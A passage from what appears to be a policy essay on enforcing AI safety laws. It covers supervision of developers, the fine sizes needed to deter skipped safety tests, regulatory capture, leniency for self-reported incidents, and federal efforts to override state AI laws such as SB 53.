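| Continuing supervision | The change of plan | Late February | A delayed release and possibly a fine |
| Independent audits or licensed private regulators | Missing test records | Around September, if the audit is annual | A fine, or loss of protection from lawsuits under Ball's scheme |

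Under a duty to publish test results, a developer that skipped a test would have to either leave a gap that anybody could see or invent a result, which requires more people to lie. A duty to "conduct appropriate testing" would not have this effect.

Supervision is the only one of the five strategies likely to catch the breach before release, and this greatly changes the size of the fine required. Suppose the chance of detection is 90 percent. If officials discover the skipped test after the release, the developer keeps its $200 million gain, so the fine has to exceed $200 million ÷ 0.9, or about $222 million. If they discover it in February and delay the release, the developer loses the gain as well. It then profits from skipping the test only in the 10 percent of cases that officials miss, and a fine above

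0.1 × $200 million ÷ 0.9 ≈ $22 million

is enough to deter it. If officials catch only half of such decisions, the fine has to exceed $200 million even with early detection. California's $1 million maximum would be enough only if they caught more than 99.5 percent.

An evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic might also notice the change of plan in February. The evaluator could warn managers and later publish, but the developer could still release the model on 1 March. A law that required the evaluator to alert an authority with the power to delay the release would combine that power with the evaluator's expertise.

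### Capture and singling out one company

Supervision is especially vulnerable to capture because supervisors have so much discretion and work largely in secret. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* quotes remedies from Wills, which include moving supervisors to another company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised. A team could also examine the same issue at every company. With five developers, it could compare how all of them ran the same test, and a supervisor who had been lenient with one of them would stand out.

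As another remedy, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting public interest groups see what the regulator sees and bring cases themselves. The Midas Project already plays part of this role for SB 53, but it can see only the documents developers publish.

OpenAI complains that California has singled it out for a problem that all the leading developers share. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that AI safety laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This argument supports special duties for a small class of companies, but it doesn't justify suing only one of them. Prosecutors have to start with some company, though, and Bonta has said he is examining Anthropic too. An authority can make its choice easier to defend by sending the same questions to every large developer and publishing its reasons for choosing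 a case. If California never acts against other companies with similar records, OpenAI's complaint will look much stronger.

### Candid companies and vague laws

If lawsuits discourage developers from reporting their own failures, the usual remedy is to punish concealment much more than the failure. If reporting an incident costs a developer $5 million in fines and extra scrutiny, and a hidden incident has a 20 percent chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed $25 million. Leniency for prompt reports would lower both figures. American pilots, for example, can avoid a penalty for an unintentional mistake if they promptly report it to a confidential system run by NASA. Leniency shouldn't cover a company that reports the same failure every month and doesn't fix it.

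California's use of general laws raises a fairness problem, because no developer could have looked up how well public nuisance law requires it to isolate a test environment. The objection is weaker against the state's claim about misleading statements, because a company knows whether its public promises match its internal records. A sensible compromise would be to use vague laws mainly to obtain orders about future conduct, and to keep large fines for deception and breaches of clear duties.

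### Companies that move and federal attempts to override state law

A developer might leave a state that enforced its laws strictly, but leaving would achieve little if it still wanted customers in New York or the EU, whose laws also apply to developers based elsewhere. However, a developer could move internal tests almost anywhere, including tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. Belfield suggests making access to advanced AI chips conditional on accepting oversight, and refusing to export them to countries without a comparable system. Governments would need years to agree on this, and the plan would fail if developers learned to train powerful models with far fewer chips.

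The federal government could weaken state enforcement more than any company's departure could. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, complained of a "patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes," according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). An industry group, the CCIA, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone. It estimates that overriding state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

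Differing state AI laws burden a small company that has to follow dozens of them. That burden is a weaker argument against the three state laws on large developers, which share the same thresholds and most of the same duties. Congress has been reluctant to block state laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way to federal rules, though EPIC argues that the agency has no such authority.

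The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar new state duties on developers but leave generally applicable laws in place. It could therefore weaken statutes such as SB 53 while leaving California free to sue under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Although the bill is meant to give developers more certainty, it would push states towards these vaguer laws.

Trahan's proposal would let more protective state laws survive, but somebody would have to decide which laws qualify. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline might count as more or less protective than a federal rule with a longer deadline and a larger fine. A judge could not tell from the two texts which authority had the staff to enforce its own rule.
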